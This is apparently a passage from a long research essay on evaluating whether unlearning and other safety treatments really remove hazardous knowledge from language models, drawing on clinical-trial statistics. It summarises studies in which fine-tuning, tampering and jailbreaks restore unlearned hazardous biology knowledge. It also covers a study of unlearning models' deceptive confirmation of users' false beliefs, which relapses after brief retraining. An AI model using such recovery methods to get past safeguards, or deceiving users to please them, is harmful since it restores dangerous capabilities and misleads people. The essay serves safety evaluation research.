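| Primary measure and add-on | 24% | 22% |
| Never exposed | 10% | 40% |
| Never exposed, with add-on | 10% | 22% |
| Gap among treated models | 18 points | 18 points |
| Gap among never-exposed models | 0 points | 18 points |
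| Difference of differences | 18 points | 0 points |

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) used a related calculation in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, a study of knowledge-graph embeddings. These are models that store facts about people and things as lists of numbers. Facts in a knowledge graph predict one another, so a model never exposed to the forgotten facts will infer some of them as it trains on new ones. The researchers therefore gave treated and never-exposed models identical further training, and counted as "leakage" only the treated model's recovery beyond that of the never-exposed one. In one test, a model treated with the unlearning method GraphDPO initially ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the never-exposed model did. After further training, its recovery exceeded the never-exposed model's by about as much as the treatment had removed.

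Identical training matters because training can change the reference model too. Gulati and Wunder measured models on a scale where 0 is the original model's performance on the deleted records and 1 is that of a model retrained without them. They then trained both kinds of model on 200 new records without deleting anything. On a dataset of scientific abstracts, the original models rose from 0 to 0.13 and the retrained ones fell from 1 to 0.91, so the update alone closed about a fifth of the gap. Comparing an updated model with a reference that lacked the update would have given the wrong answer.

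The four-group design also relies on an assumption. König and colleagues note that a difference-in-differences analysis requires the groups to have followed parallel trends in the absence of treatment. The corresponding requirement here is that a treated run with no residue learns the hazard as easily as a never-exposed model, and that the add-on protects both equally well. The primary measure may violate this requirement by changing how the model learns. Suppose never-exposed models relapse 40 per cent of the time, but the primary measure lowers this to 20 per cent in runs with no residue. If a quarter of the treated runs contain residue and all of those relapse, they add 25 percentage points to the treated group's relapse rate and the other runs add 15. The total is also 40 per cent, so comparing the two rates would not reveal the residue.

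One remedy is to give the primary measure to some never-exposed models too. This is possible with refusal training but much more awkward with unlearning, because most unlearning methods train the model on the hazardous material, after which it is no longer strictly never-exposed.

### Whether the add-on is needed at all

Once never-exposed models are available, the add-on is unnecessary for testing removal. The primary-only arm and the untreated never-exposed group differ by

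r·s + (1 − r)·b − b = r·(s − b)

This difference is 42 minus 10, or 32 points, in the trial with residue, and zero in the trial with fresh learning only. The comparison needs two groups instead of four, and its result is clearer. With 100 runs in each group, a 32-point gap is about five and a half times its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation). The 18-point difference of differences is only about 2.3 times its standard error, because it combines the noise of four groups.

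The simple comparison can also detect residue that the four-group comparison misses. Suppose half the treated runs contain residue, with s = 0.9 and e = 0.4, while b and d are both 0.6. Then s·e and b·d are both 0.36, so the difference of differences is zero. But the treated models relapse 75 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the never-exposed models.

None of this works unless s is well above b, which depends on the length of the relapse test. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made image classifiers forget one class of picture, then retrained them on five examples of it. They counted a classifier as recovered when it was right about that class 90 per cent of the time. Seven of ten never-exposed classifiers recovered, all between epochs 44 and 48 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). All three runs with an unlearning method called SSD recovered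 between epochs 25 and 35. A relapse test that stopped at epoch 40 would have shown recovery in all three SSD runs and in none of the ten never-exposed classifiers. At epoch 50 it would have shown recovery in all three SSD runs and in seven of the ten never-exposed classifiers, a difference that is weak evidence of anything with so few runs.

With POUR-D, another of the methods, the model relapsed in two runs out of three, both by epoch 16. At epoch 50 that rate is no worse than the never-exposed rate, but the two relapses took about a third of the time. Time to relapse can therefore reveal residue when the final relapse rate does not.

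The add-on becomes useful for testing removal when there is no never-exposed model to compare with, which Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, describe as the usual situation. But without that reference, an add-on trial needs outside knowledge. If researchers have a good estimate of b, perhaps from other models, they can compare it directly with the relapse rate in the primary-only arm, without the add-on. The add-on arm helps only when they know more about d than about b, which means they have good reason to think that the add-on cannot slow fresh learning but are unsure how quickly a clean model would learn the hazard.

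A laboratory that cannot afford to train a never-exposed version of its largest model could instead train small models, with and without the add-on, and estimate b and d from those. König and colleagues consider this kind of experiment strong on internal validity, but warn that only experiments at a larger scale can confirm that a result holds there. A near-zero d in a small model is therefore some reason to expect the same in a large one, but no more than that.

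The add-on also matters to a developer deciding whether to adopt it. A developer who wants fewer relapses gets 18 fewer per hundred runs in either of the two trials and has little need to know where the reduction came from, as long as real attacks resemble the relapse test. This is the ordinary purpose of an add-on trial in medicine. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the American medicines regulator, notes that the design "is useful only when standard treatment is not fully effective", which is almost always so. The guidance assumes that the standard treatment is incomplete, whereas someone testing for removal tries to infer this from the result.

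### When the arms do not differ

An add-on trial that finds no gap is much harder to interpret. In the earlier trial with residue, 40 per cent of the treated runs have some left. If the add-on does nothing (e = 0), both arms relapse at 42 per cent. If the add-on works but the relapse test reveals residue only one time in ten, the gap shrinks from 18 points to two. If the add-on and the test both work but each arm has only 20 runs, the trial will fail to reach statistical significance at least three times in four. Someone who wanted to believe that the hazard had been removed could mistake any of these results for support.

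The FDA guidance defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference demonstrates assay sensitivity, but a trial that finds none leaves open whether the treatment was ineffective or the trial could not have detected an effect. The guidance recommends a trial with three groups: the new treatment, a placebo, and a drug with an established effect. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the new drug is probably ineffective, since the trial was able to detect an effect.

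In an AI trial, the positive control serves the same purpose as the established drug. Researchers take models that they know contain residue, for example because they gave them only a superficial treatment, and randomise these to the add-on or nothing. High relapse without the add-on shows that the relapse test works, and lower relapse with it shows that the add-on works. The results also let researchers put an upper limit on residue when the main trial finds no difference. Suppose the positive controls relapse at 90 per cent without the add-on and 45 per cent with it, so that s·e is about 0.45. In the main trial, 40 of 100 runs relapse in each arm. The true gap could still be up to about 11 points (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). If the add-on never makes fresh learning easier, then r is at most 0.11 divided by 0.45, or about 25 per cent. A well-run trial of 200 runs that found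 no difference therefore could not rule out residue in a quarter of them.

That calculation assumes that the residue in question is as easy to find and treat as the residue in the positive control, but it may be much harder. Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to small language models, then tried to remove them. Their screen compared how badly a model predicted the facts to be forgotten with how badly it predicted similar facts it had never seen. On models without unlearning, the screen detected the retained knowledge in all 45 combinations of model and random seed, and it correctly passed the never-exposed model in 44. They then artificially lowered the scores of the correct answers in models that still had the knowledge. In 12 of the 45 combinations, this simple change passed every test that did not involve retraining.

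An earlier version of the same screen could not have rejected any model, however much the model remembered. It compared four forgotten facts with four never-seen ones, and with so few facts, even the most extreme result has a one-in-70 probability of arising by chance. The researchers were screening up to 20 candidate models at a time, and after correcting for this, they needed a probability below one in 400 to reject a model. The screen rejected none of 820 candidates. With sixteen never-seen facts instead of four, it rejected 498.

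A candidate that survives a better screen may still differ from a never-exposed model. To show that two groups are alike, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and claim equivalence only if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. Yang and Yeung based their margin on how much independently retrained reference models differ from one another. Of the 322 candidates that survived the sixteen-fact screen, 28 per cent were equivalent to the never-learned level by this standard. For the rest, the results did not establish whether any residue remained.

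Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes many runs. If 10 of 100 runs relapse in each of two groups, the usual 90 per cent interval for the difference extends about seven points either way, so even these identical rates could not establish equivalence within five points. Gulati and Wunder fixed an acceptable band for their test score before the final experiments, but they describe it as an engineering tolerance and state that three runs cannot establish statistical equivalence. Yong and colleagues treat a model that falls outside the range of the retrained ones as inconsistent with retraining, but for a model inside the range they report only that they detected no signature.

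A claim of removal requires the primary-only models to be equivalent to never-exposed models. Equivalence between the primary-only and add-on arms is not enough, because it could just mean that the add-on is useless.

The FDA guidance observes that researchers who hope to find a difference have strong reasons to run a careful trial, since most mistakes make a difference harder to see. Such mistakes can help researchers who hope to find no difference, so they have less reason to be careful. A developer testing its own claim to have removed a hazard is in this position, because a short relapse test, a weak add-on and a small number of runs all favour the claim.

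### When nothing relapses

A primary-only arm with no relapses is the most encouraging result a developer could get, but it doesn't prove that the hazard is gone. For such results, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review drug safety, advises asking how thorough the search for harm was and how many patients it covered. It also gives the "rule of three": if none of n patients has an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

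The rule is an approximation for samples larger than about 30, but the exact figure is easy to work out. If each run relapses with probability p, the chance that n runs all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the data do not exclude at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 runs without a relapse, the upper limit on the relapse rate is 13.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Excluding a relapse rate of 5 per cent at that confidence level takes 59 clean runs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula over the rule of three because the formula also works at other confidence levels. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit for 20 clean runs is 20.6 per cent.

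These limits apply to the relapse rate, and the limit on residue is higher. If residue shows up as relapse only half the time, 20 clean runs are compatible with residue in almost 28 per cent of runs. The runs counted must also be training runs, so ten thousand harmless answers from a single model count as one run.

### Residue and the cured fraction

Medical statisticians have a model for a closely related problem, since some patients after surgery are cured and others only appear to be. The mixture cure model, which dates from around 1950, treats the patients as two hidden groups. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, write it, leaving out patient characteristics, as

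S(t) = π + (1 − π)·S_u(t)

S(t) is the share of patients still free of relapse at time t, π is the cured fraction, and S_u(t) is the share of uncured patients still free of relapse at time t. As the uncured patients relapse, S(t) levels off at π. In a trial on AI models, t would be the amount of relapse training and π would correspond to 1 − r, the share of runs without residue. *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects* uses this kind of model to separate treatments that cure more patients from treatments that only delay relapse. The same distinction would apply to add-ons that remove residue and add-ons that only slow its return.

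Putter and Andersen are sceptical of the approach. They simulated 5,000 patients, none of them cured, whose risk of relapse rose and fell in waves. When follow-up ended during a lull, standard tests indicated that the curve had levelled off and that follow-up was long enough, and the model estimated that roughly 55 per cent were cured. When they extended follow-up to the next lull, the estimate fell to 25 per cent. Relapse training could also produce false plateaus, for instance if a model makes no visible progress for a while and then suddenly recovers. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* sensibly starts from the hypothesis that follow-up was too short and requires evidence to reject it.

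Events that prevent a relapse cause a different kind of error. In data on 1,406 leukaemia patients after bone marrow transplants, patients over 30 were more likely than younger ones to die before they could relapse, so the cure model made them look slightly more likely to be cured. The equivalent in a trial on an AI model is a run that breaks down during the relapse test and can no longer do anything competently, hazardous or otherwise. Researchers should report such runs separately, because counting them as free of relapse would make a destructive add-on look excellent.

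With AI models, a true plateau may not exist. Given enough training on hazardous material, even a clean model will probably learn the hazard, so the curve for runs without residue will eventually fall too. Cancer statisticians face the same problem when they study deaths from any cause, because cured patients eventually die of something else. They use the term "statistical cure", which Putter and Andersen explain as the point at which the patients' death rate has fallen to that of the general population. In a model trial, the never-exposed models would take the place of the general population.

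## Direct tests: retraining the treated model and comparing it with one that never had the hazard

Most researchers who doubt that unlearning removes anything have tested it more directly than an add-on trial would, by retraining the treated model to see whether the hazard returns. Because models that never had the hazard are scarce, some of these researchers have looked for other ways to rule out that the model learned it anew from the retraining.

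### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had been treated to remove several hundred unrelated facts, retrained them on four-fifths of those facts, and then asked about the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one historical event doesn't help anyone guess the year of another, so the retraining could not have taught the held-out answers. If a model gets them right, they must still have been in its weights.

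This design fixes the fresh-learning rate b in advance at the level of guessing, so it needs no never-exposed model. Retraining can still bring back the held-out facts because the unlearning treated all the facts alike, and undoing its effect on some tends to undo it on the others. According to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a blog post about the same work, the fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer, which would not help if the information were gone.

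Deeb and Roger also give a definition of removal that works one fact at a time. Write Y for the correct answer to a question, θ for the model's weights after its original training, and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the fact if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the answer. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact would have ended up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training.

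The experiments used a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three kinds of unlearning. One was representation misdirection. Another, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the forget set badly and other text well. The third trains it on wrong answers. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events and WMDP questions, and the main results covered only treatments that cost the model no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on other material. Deeb and Roger retrained the original model in the same way and compared the two:

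recovery rate = treated model's held-out accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's held-out accuracy after retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. Most of the knowledge had survived, but the rate slightly overstates how much, because a model with no knowledge would still score 25 per cent on four-choice questions by guessing. If the original model scored 70 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 62 per cent, which keeps about four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

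Unlearning looked better on invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. They warn that experiments on facts taught after pretraining may overestimate how robust unlearning is. Many unlearning experiments teach the model something new and then remove it, because this is much cheaper than filtering a pretraining corpus.

An older kind of relapse test retrains the model on the forgotten material itself and counts the training steps until the knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows how many steps would indicate removal, and that some methods are designed to slow fine-tuning without removing anything. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some evaluations add so much new information to the model that they re-teach it the forgotten material. They recommend tests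 that add as little information as possible.

The held-out design meets that recommendation, but it only suits hazards made up of separate facts. Deeb and Roger had to drop WMDP questions that tested a skill or shared information with other questions. Someone who practises breaking into ten computer systems will probably be better at breaking into an eleventh, so if the hazard is a skill, the model could succeed on held-out examples because of what it learned in retraining. A low score on the held-out facts does not quite prove removal either, because a different kind of retraining might have recovered them.

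### How fast unlearned knowledge comes back

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran a much wider comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, saved eight versions from each method at different stages of treatment, and added one published model, for 65 in all. They then tried 11 ways of bringing back the model's knowledge of hazardous biology. In five, they searched for prompts that would elicit it, and in the other six they changed the model's internal activations or its weights.

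The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions that the original model and five of the treated models answered correctly, and a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of their ordinary conversation.

| Treatment | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| Representation misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
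| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

All five treated models would pass the ordinary test, and most still do well under the prompt attacks. Tampering restored most of the hazardous capability in nearly all of them. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. The model treated with tamper attack resistance recovered the least, but it had trouble producing fluent text, so it may have been too damaged to learn much.

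The benchmark did not include a model that had never been exposed to the hazard, and some of its fine-tuning used biology papers, so new learning could explain part of the recovery. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because a few steps of training on papers would have to teach a model most of what the original had learned from an enormous pretraining corpus. It is much more likely that the treatment left some of the original knowledge in place, though the benchmark can't measure how much.

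A relapse test based on retraining can be useful even when a company keeps its weights secret and users can only send prompts. Che and colleagues found that a model's vulnerability to fine-tuning correlated with its vulnerability to prompt attacks, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more. The test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might bring out.

Researchers have since confirmed that the ordinary test reveals little. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, compared several methods on the WMDP biology questions, of which the untreated model answered 69 per cent correctly. Representation misdirection lowered this to 25.0 per cent and simNPO to 26.1 per cent. When the researchers tried a range of jailbreaks, the highest scores were 28.1 per cent for representation misdirection and 60.1 per cent for simNPO.

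Diamant and colleagues take this as a sign that representation misdirection robustly erased the knowledge, but that seems premature. The treated model also got only 26 of their 100 harmless questions on neighbouring topics right, while the untreated model got all 100. The treatment had removed most of the surrounding biology too, or at least the model's ability to answer questions about it. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, another model treated with representation misdirection also resisted prompts fairly well, but scored 57 per cent after tampering.

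### When the outcome measure decides the verdict

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) describes a treatment that makes a model worse at predicting hazardous text and is meant to leave its handling of similar harmless requests unchanged. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B complied with 17.9 per cent of a set of harmful requests before treatment and 1.5 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity questions fell only slightly, from 49.3 to 48.0 per cent.

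A developer could conclude that the hazard was almost gone or that the treatment had done almost nothing, depending on whether they measured only compliance or only multiple-choice accuracy. Ronchetti's explanation is that the treatment mainly makes the model more likely to refuse and leaves its knowledge in place. The results for another model, SmolLM3-3B, support this, since it hardly ever refused harmful requests either before or after treatment. The treatment seems to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse.

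Ronchetti also ran a relapse test, training the treated Qwen model on hazardous text and checking whether the hazard came back. It did not, and Ronchetti describes the treatment as durably resistant to relearning. But the test measured relapse by multiple-choice accuracy, which had dropped by only about one point and so could regain only about one point. With 1,987 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 1.1 points from chance alone. A second version of the treatment passed the same test even though it had not reduced compliance with harmful requests at all (18.7 per cent afterwards). An informative test would have counted how many harmful requests the model complied with after retraining.

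Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate a relapse too. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined the answers that fine-tuned models gave to WMDP questions and found that only 40 to 47 per cent of the apparently recovered answers looked genuine. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the answer or the text had degenerated. When gradient difference was the unlearning method, fine-tuning also raised the model's score on general knowledge, so part of its apparent relapse was probably a general recovery from the damage that unlearning had done.

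### Relapse tests for behaviours

Researchers cannot split a behaviour into separate facts, retrain the model on some and test it on the rest. If they retrain a model to lie about geography and it then lies about history, the lying may have generalised from the new training. Testing on questions outside the retraining set therefore does not rule out fresh learning, which researchers have to measure some other way.

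In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove deceptive behaviour from two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Both models answered correctly when asked neutrally, but often confirmed a user's mistaken belief when instructed to please the user. Tang and Khanna trained each model on its own honest answers, each preceded by a short acknowledgement of the pressure to please the user and a decision to ignore it. On new questions, the deception rate fell from 67 to 1.0 per cent in QwQ and from 50 to 2.5 per cent in R1.

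Ten steps of retraining on deceptive answers brought back most of the deception. By a cruder automatic count, QwQ's deception rate rose from 3 to 59 per cent, compared with 71 per cent before any treatment. R1's rose from 7 to 79 per cent, higher than the untreated model's 63 per cent.

To estimate how often retraining teaches deception afresh, Tang and Khanna gave the untreated models the same retraining and looked at the questions on which they had originally stayed honest. The untreated QwQ then deceived on 44 per cent of these questions, and the untreated R1 on 31 per cent. The treated models relapsed more readily, which suggests that some of the original hazard remained. But the comparison may overstate how much remained. The untreated models had resisted the pressure on these questions, so they were probably harder than average to corrupt there, and the true rate of fresh learning on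 ordinary questions could be higher. This could matter a good deal for QwQ, where the treated and untreated rates differed by only 15 points.

Harmless retraining had almost no effect. Tang and Khanna tested this on models given a close variant of the treatment, with the same honest answers but no acknowledgement of the pressure. They trained these models for 100 steps on the models' own honest answers to related questions, and deception stayed at 2 per cent in QwQ and 6 per cent in R1. A treatment that ten steps of deceptive data could undo would therefore have passed a relapse test that used harmless data.

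Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also used harmless retraining, on a milder but related behaviour. Language models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the user adds a hint, or cue, such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the cue. Gupta and colleagues compared four versions of it on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 2 and 8 billion parameters. One version trains on the model's answers, two on its internal activity, and one on how often it picks the suggested letter.

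All four versions made the models follow wrong cues of the trained kind less often. Two removed at least three-quarters of this behaviour in Gemma, and the other two removed about half. But cues that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as cues that named a wrong one, so the models had learned to discount the cue itself.

How well the treatment worked also depended on the position of the cue, a single sentence that always came before the question in training. When test questions kept that order, every version of the treatment removed 80 to 100 per cent of wrong-cue following. When the cue came after the answer options, the two versions that train on internal activity removed only 14 to 28 per cent.

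To test for relapse, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned every treated model on ordinary, harmless instructions. They had predicted that each version would lose at least a quarter of its improvement. The Gemma models lost between 19 and 45 per cent of their improvement, and three of the four versions met the prediction, which on its own looks like a relapse.

However, Gupta and colleagues gave the original, untreated models the same fine-tuning, and they also became more prone to follow cues. After subtracting the increase in the original Gemma model, they found that the relapse in all four treated Gemma versions differed from zero by no more than the variation between random seeds. One treated Llama version still relapsed by 16 per cent of its improvement. The relapse was positive in all three training runs, but with so few runs its confidence interval included zero.

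The subtraction shows how misleading a relapse test without a comparison group can be, but not that the treated models were free of the hazard. The original model still had the hazard fully intact, and a never-exposed model might have responded to the fine-tuning quite differently. The original also followed cues more often to begin with, so it had less room to get worse. Gupta and colleagues found that the ranking of the Llama versions changed when they measured relapse in log-odds, which makes some allowance for different starting points. The harmless data also came from the same source as some of the training data for one version. At most, the test supports the conclusion that any extra relapse was too small to detect with three runs.

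### What internal measurements add

Researchers can also look for residue of the hazard inside a model without retraining it. This avoids the main weakness of relapse tests, because it doesn't change the weights and so cannot teach the model anything.

Gupta and colleagues had the unusual advantage that earlier work had traced cue following to a small circuit of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some of these heads read the cue and others pass its effect to the answer. In cases where a treated model still followed a wrong cue, the researchers replaced the activity of the circuit's heads with their activity on the same question without the cue, a technique called patching. This corrected between 60 and 91 per cent of the remaining errors, much as it did in the original model. Patching randomly chosen heads from the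 same layers corrected at most 12 per cent.

So consistency training had left the old mechanism in working order. In the two versions that train on internal activity, most of the change was in layers before the circuit, which suggests that less of the cue was reaching it. This agrees with the finding that moving the cue restored much of the behaviour. The relapse test could not detect this residue.

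Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, had earlier used patching to study unlearned knowledge, and had also restored parts of the original weights to see what returned. They concluded that unlearning by fine-tuning changes how a model retrieves its knowledge but does not erase it, and that most of the effect comes from the final layer.

Simpler internal measurements, such as linear probes, are less reliable. A probe that finds nothing is poor evidence of removal, because it reads a model's activations, and the weights can hold information that the activations don't show at that moment. Li and colleagues cited such a result when they introduced representation misdirection, but Deeb and Roger point out that jailbreaks still extract the knowledge from models treated this way, even though probes do badly on them.

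A positive probe result can also mislead. Tang and Khanna found that their treated models still represented the pressure to deceive. This is weak evidence that some of the hazard remained, since an honest model also has to detect that a user wants a false answer, and they had trained their models to say so. Their probes also indicated that the treatment worked through an opposing shift in the late layers. This is stronger evidence, because a few steps of retraining could plausibly cancel such a shift.

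The weights as a whole may also give clues to whether a hazard is gone. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on forgotten data rebounded under retraining after a wide variety of unlearning methods, but stayed at 50 per cent in a model that had never had the data. Two measurements predicted how well a treated model would resist relearning: the distance between its weights and the original model's, and whether models with weights partway between the two would still perform well. Either could serve as a warning sign that takes little compute, but neither is enough to show removal, because a treatment that wrecks a model also moves its weights a long way.

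Patching is the most convincing of these methods, but it depends on knowing which parts of the model produce the hazard. Researchers had already found the circuit for cue following, but nobody has similarly identified the parts that produce the ability to design a pathogen. Even if they had, the result would need to be compared with a never-exposed model, which might contain some of the same parts for other purposes. The cue circuit already exists when pretraining ends, so every ordinary language model may have it.

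### The GRAM experiment in detail

Unlike most of these experiments, the GRAM study by Roland and colleagues included models that had never been exposed to the hazard. It compared these filtered models with modular models whose hazardous modules the researchers had deleted, and with models that had undergone unlearning by entropy maximisation.

The modular models needed testing as much as the unlearned ones. In the 800-million-parameter models, the shared weights also learned from hazardous text about half the time, although Anthropic's summary describes them as frozen whenever GRAM trains on such text. Roland and colleagues let the shared weights learn from this text because doing so improved the model's general performance, but some of the hazard could have leaked into weights that remain after the deletion.

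The researchers scored each model with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that a fully exposed model needed to predict a given kind of text as well as the model under test. A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts the text as well as the finished, fully exposed one. The ratio magnifies small differences in prediction when it is near 1, because predictions improve very slowly towards the end of training.

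The clearest figures come from the small models trained on children's stories, with three training runs per method. The table gives the average compute ratios on the removed topics before and after brief retraining on those topics.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered (never exposed) | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Modular, with modules deleted | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
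| Unlearned by entropy maximisation | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

The filtered models had no residue to recover, so their improvement of 0.09 measures fresh learning. The modular models improved by the same amount. The unlearned models ended 0.11 above the filtered ones, nearly level with a model that had never gone through unlearning. Fresh learning cannot explain that extra 0.11, so entropy maximisation must have left residue.

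The modular and filtered models match closely even after allowing for chance. The combined margins of error put the modular models between 0.04 below and 0.01 above the filtered ones after retraining. Roland and colleagues did not test for equivalence against a margin chosen in advance, and three runs are few, but any extra hazard left in the modular models was probably small on this measure.

The models' stories help explain the ratios. One prompt described a boy named Samuel who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside his house. The fully exposed model continued with a spaceship and a green alien. A model trained without stories about aliens introduced a little robot, as did the modular model after deletion. In the unlearned model's story, Samuel investigated a humming pantry. All four models could still write a story, which is why the ratios on removed topics stay so far above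 zero.

The experiment with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp gave the same ranking. But both experiments tested only one unlearning method, entropy maximisation, so the results don't show that every treatment applied after pretraining would fail in the same way.

Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison between modular and filtered models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing every subject except virology. The modular models stayed close to the filtered ones at every size. At larger sizes, both kinds fell further behind the fully exposed model on the removed subjects and recovered less when retrained.

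Part of that growing resistance comes from the design of the test. The researchers retrained every model on the same amount of text, about half a million tokens per subject, while the original training data grew with the model. The retraining text was roughly a fifth of the text on each subject in the full training set for the smallest models, and about 0.2 per cent for the largest. An attacker who scaled up the retraining along with the model might have done better. The researchers also ran each method only once at each of the two largest sizes. The scaling experiment did not include entropy maximisation, so it cannot show whether unlearning gets better or worse as models grow.

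### Why a clean reference model is hard to get

Repeating this experiment on a leading commercial system would require several extra pretraining runs, and Anthropic calls the cost of training separate filtered models at that scale prohibitive. Roland and colleagues did only a single run at 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

The filter also has to catch the text on forbidden subjects. With half of the training data unlabelled, the filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on those subjects, compared with 0.60 for the modular models. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject, so deleting the module removes that too.

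A leaky filter would bias a test of removal in favour of the developer's claim. If the supposedly never-exposed model has learned much of the hazard, a treated model can match it while still retaining much of the hazard. Researchers could check for leaks by searching the filtered data for hazardous passages, but a search that uses the same classifier as the filter will miss the same passages.

Even a perfect filter cannot stop a model from rebuilding a hazard from general knowledge, and Anthropic acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with that knowledge for any method to separate. The scaling results are mildly reassuring, because larger filtered models fell further behind on the removed subjects than smaller ones did. Roland and colleagues suspect this is because small models learn mostly the general structure of language, which any text can teach, while larger models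 learn more that is specific to a subject.

But these experiments measured how well a model predicts specialist text, and the largest model had 5 billion parameters. A far more capable model might predict the wording of a virology paper just as poorly and still be able to work out the paper's conclusions by reasoning.

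## Experiments that already compare one safety measure with two

Most retraining experiments compare models that have had one safety measure with untreated or never-exposed models. A few studies also give some of the models a second measure, so the studies resemble add-on trials, although the researchers didn't design them as such. In several of these studies, the models had learned little or none of the hazard to begin with, so the results show whether an add-on can help when hardly any of the hazard remains.

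### Adding circuit breaking to filtered models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and filtered out text on dangerous biology for the others. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version used a classifier to let some of these documents back in during the final stage. The researchers then applied circuit breaking to both filtered and unfiltered models. For some versions, they added latent adversarial training, which trains the model to behave well while they disturb its internal activations to bring out the hazard.

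They measured the hazard with WMDP's biology questions, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. So they made two stricter tests. One kept 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The other had 1,076 questions and made the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering and circuit breaking both lowered the scores a lot. Filtering did slightly better than circuit breaking when the model rated answers separately, but slightly worse on ordinary multiple choice.

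Retraining showed a much clearer difference between the two measures. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers. Circuit breaking on the unfiltered model failed even when the researchers retrained it on WikiText, a collection of harmless text with no particular connection to biology. The filtered models got no better at the questions after the same WikiText training, so it did not teach the answers. Circuit breaking must therefore have left some hazardous knowledge in the unfiltered model.

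That result did not require an add-on. Comparing filtered models with and without circuit breaking does resemble an add-on trial. Filtering is the primary measure, although it prevents the hazard instead of removing it, and the filtered model is close to one that was never exposed to the hazardous material. If add-ons worked only on what remains of a hazard, circuit breaking should have had almost no effect on the filtered model.

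Circuit breaking still made the filtered models more resistant to few-shot prompts containing 16 worked questions and answers, and to latent-space attacks, which search for a change to the model's internal activations that makes it answer correctly. It made little difference to their resistance to retraining on hazardous papers.

Adding circuit breaking to filtered models showed the clearest benefit in a test that put the hazardous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. Models that had only been filtered did well because they could still use the abstract, but filtered models with circuit breaking did badly. Circuit breaking cannot have done this by removing residual knowledge from the weights, because the answers were in the prompt. It must have impaired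 the models' ability to use biological information they were given.

The benefit against few-shot and latent-space attacks is harder to interpret. The filter may have missed some hazardous text, in which case circuit breaking could have acted on real residue. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the latent-space attacks mostly brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, because the same attacks failed when the model had to rate each answer separately. If so, the benefit is not evidence of residue. No combination of measures withstood retraining followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

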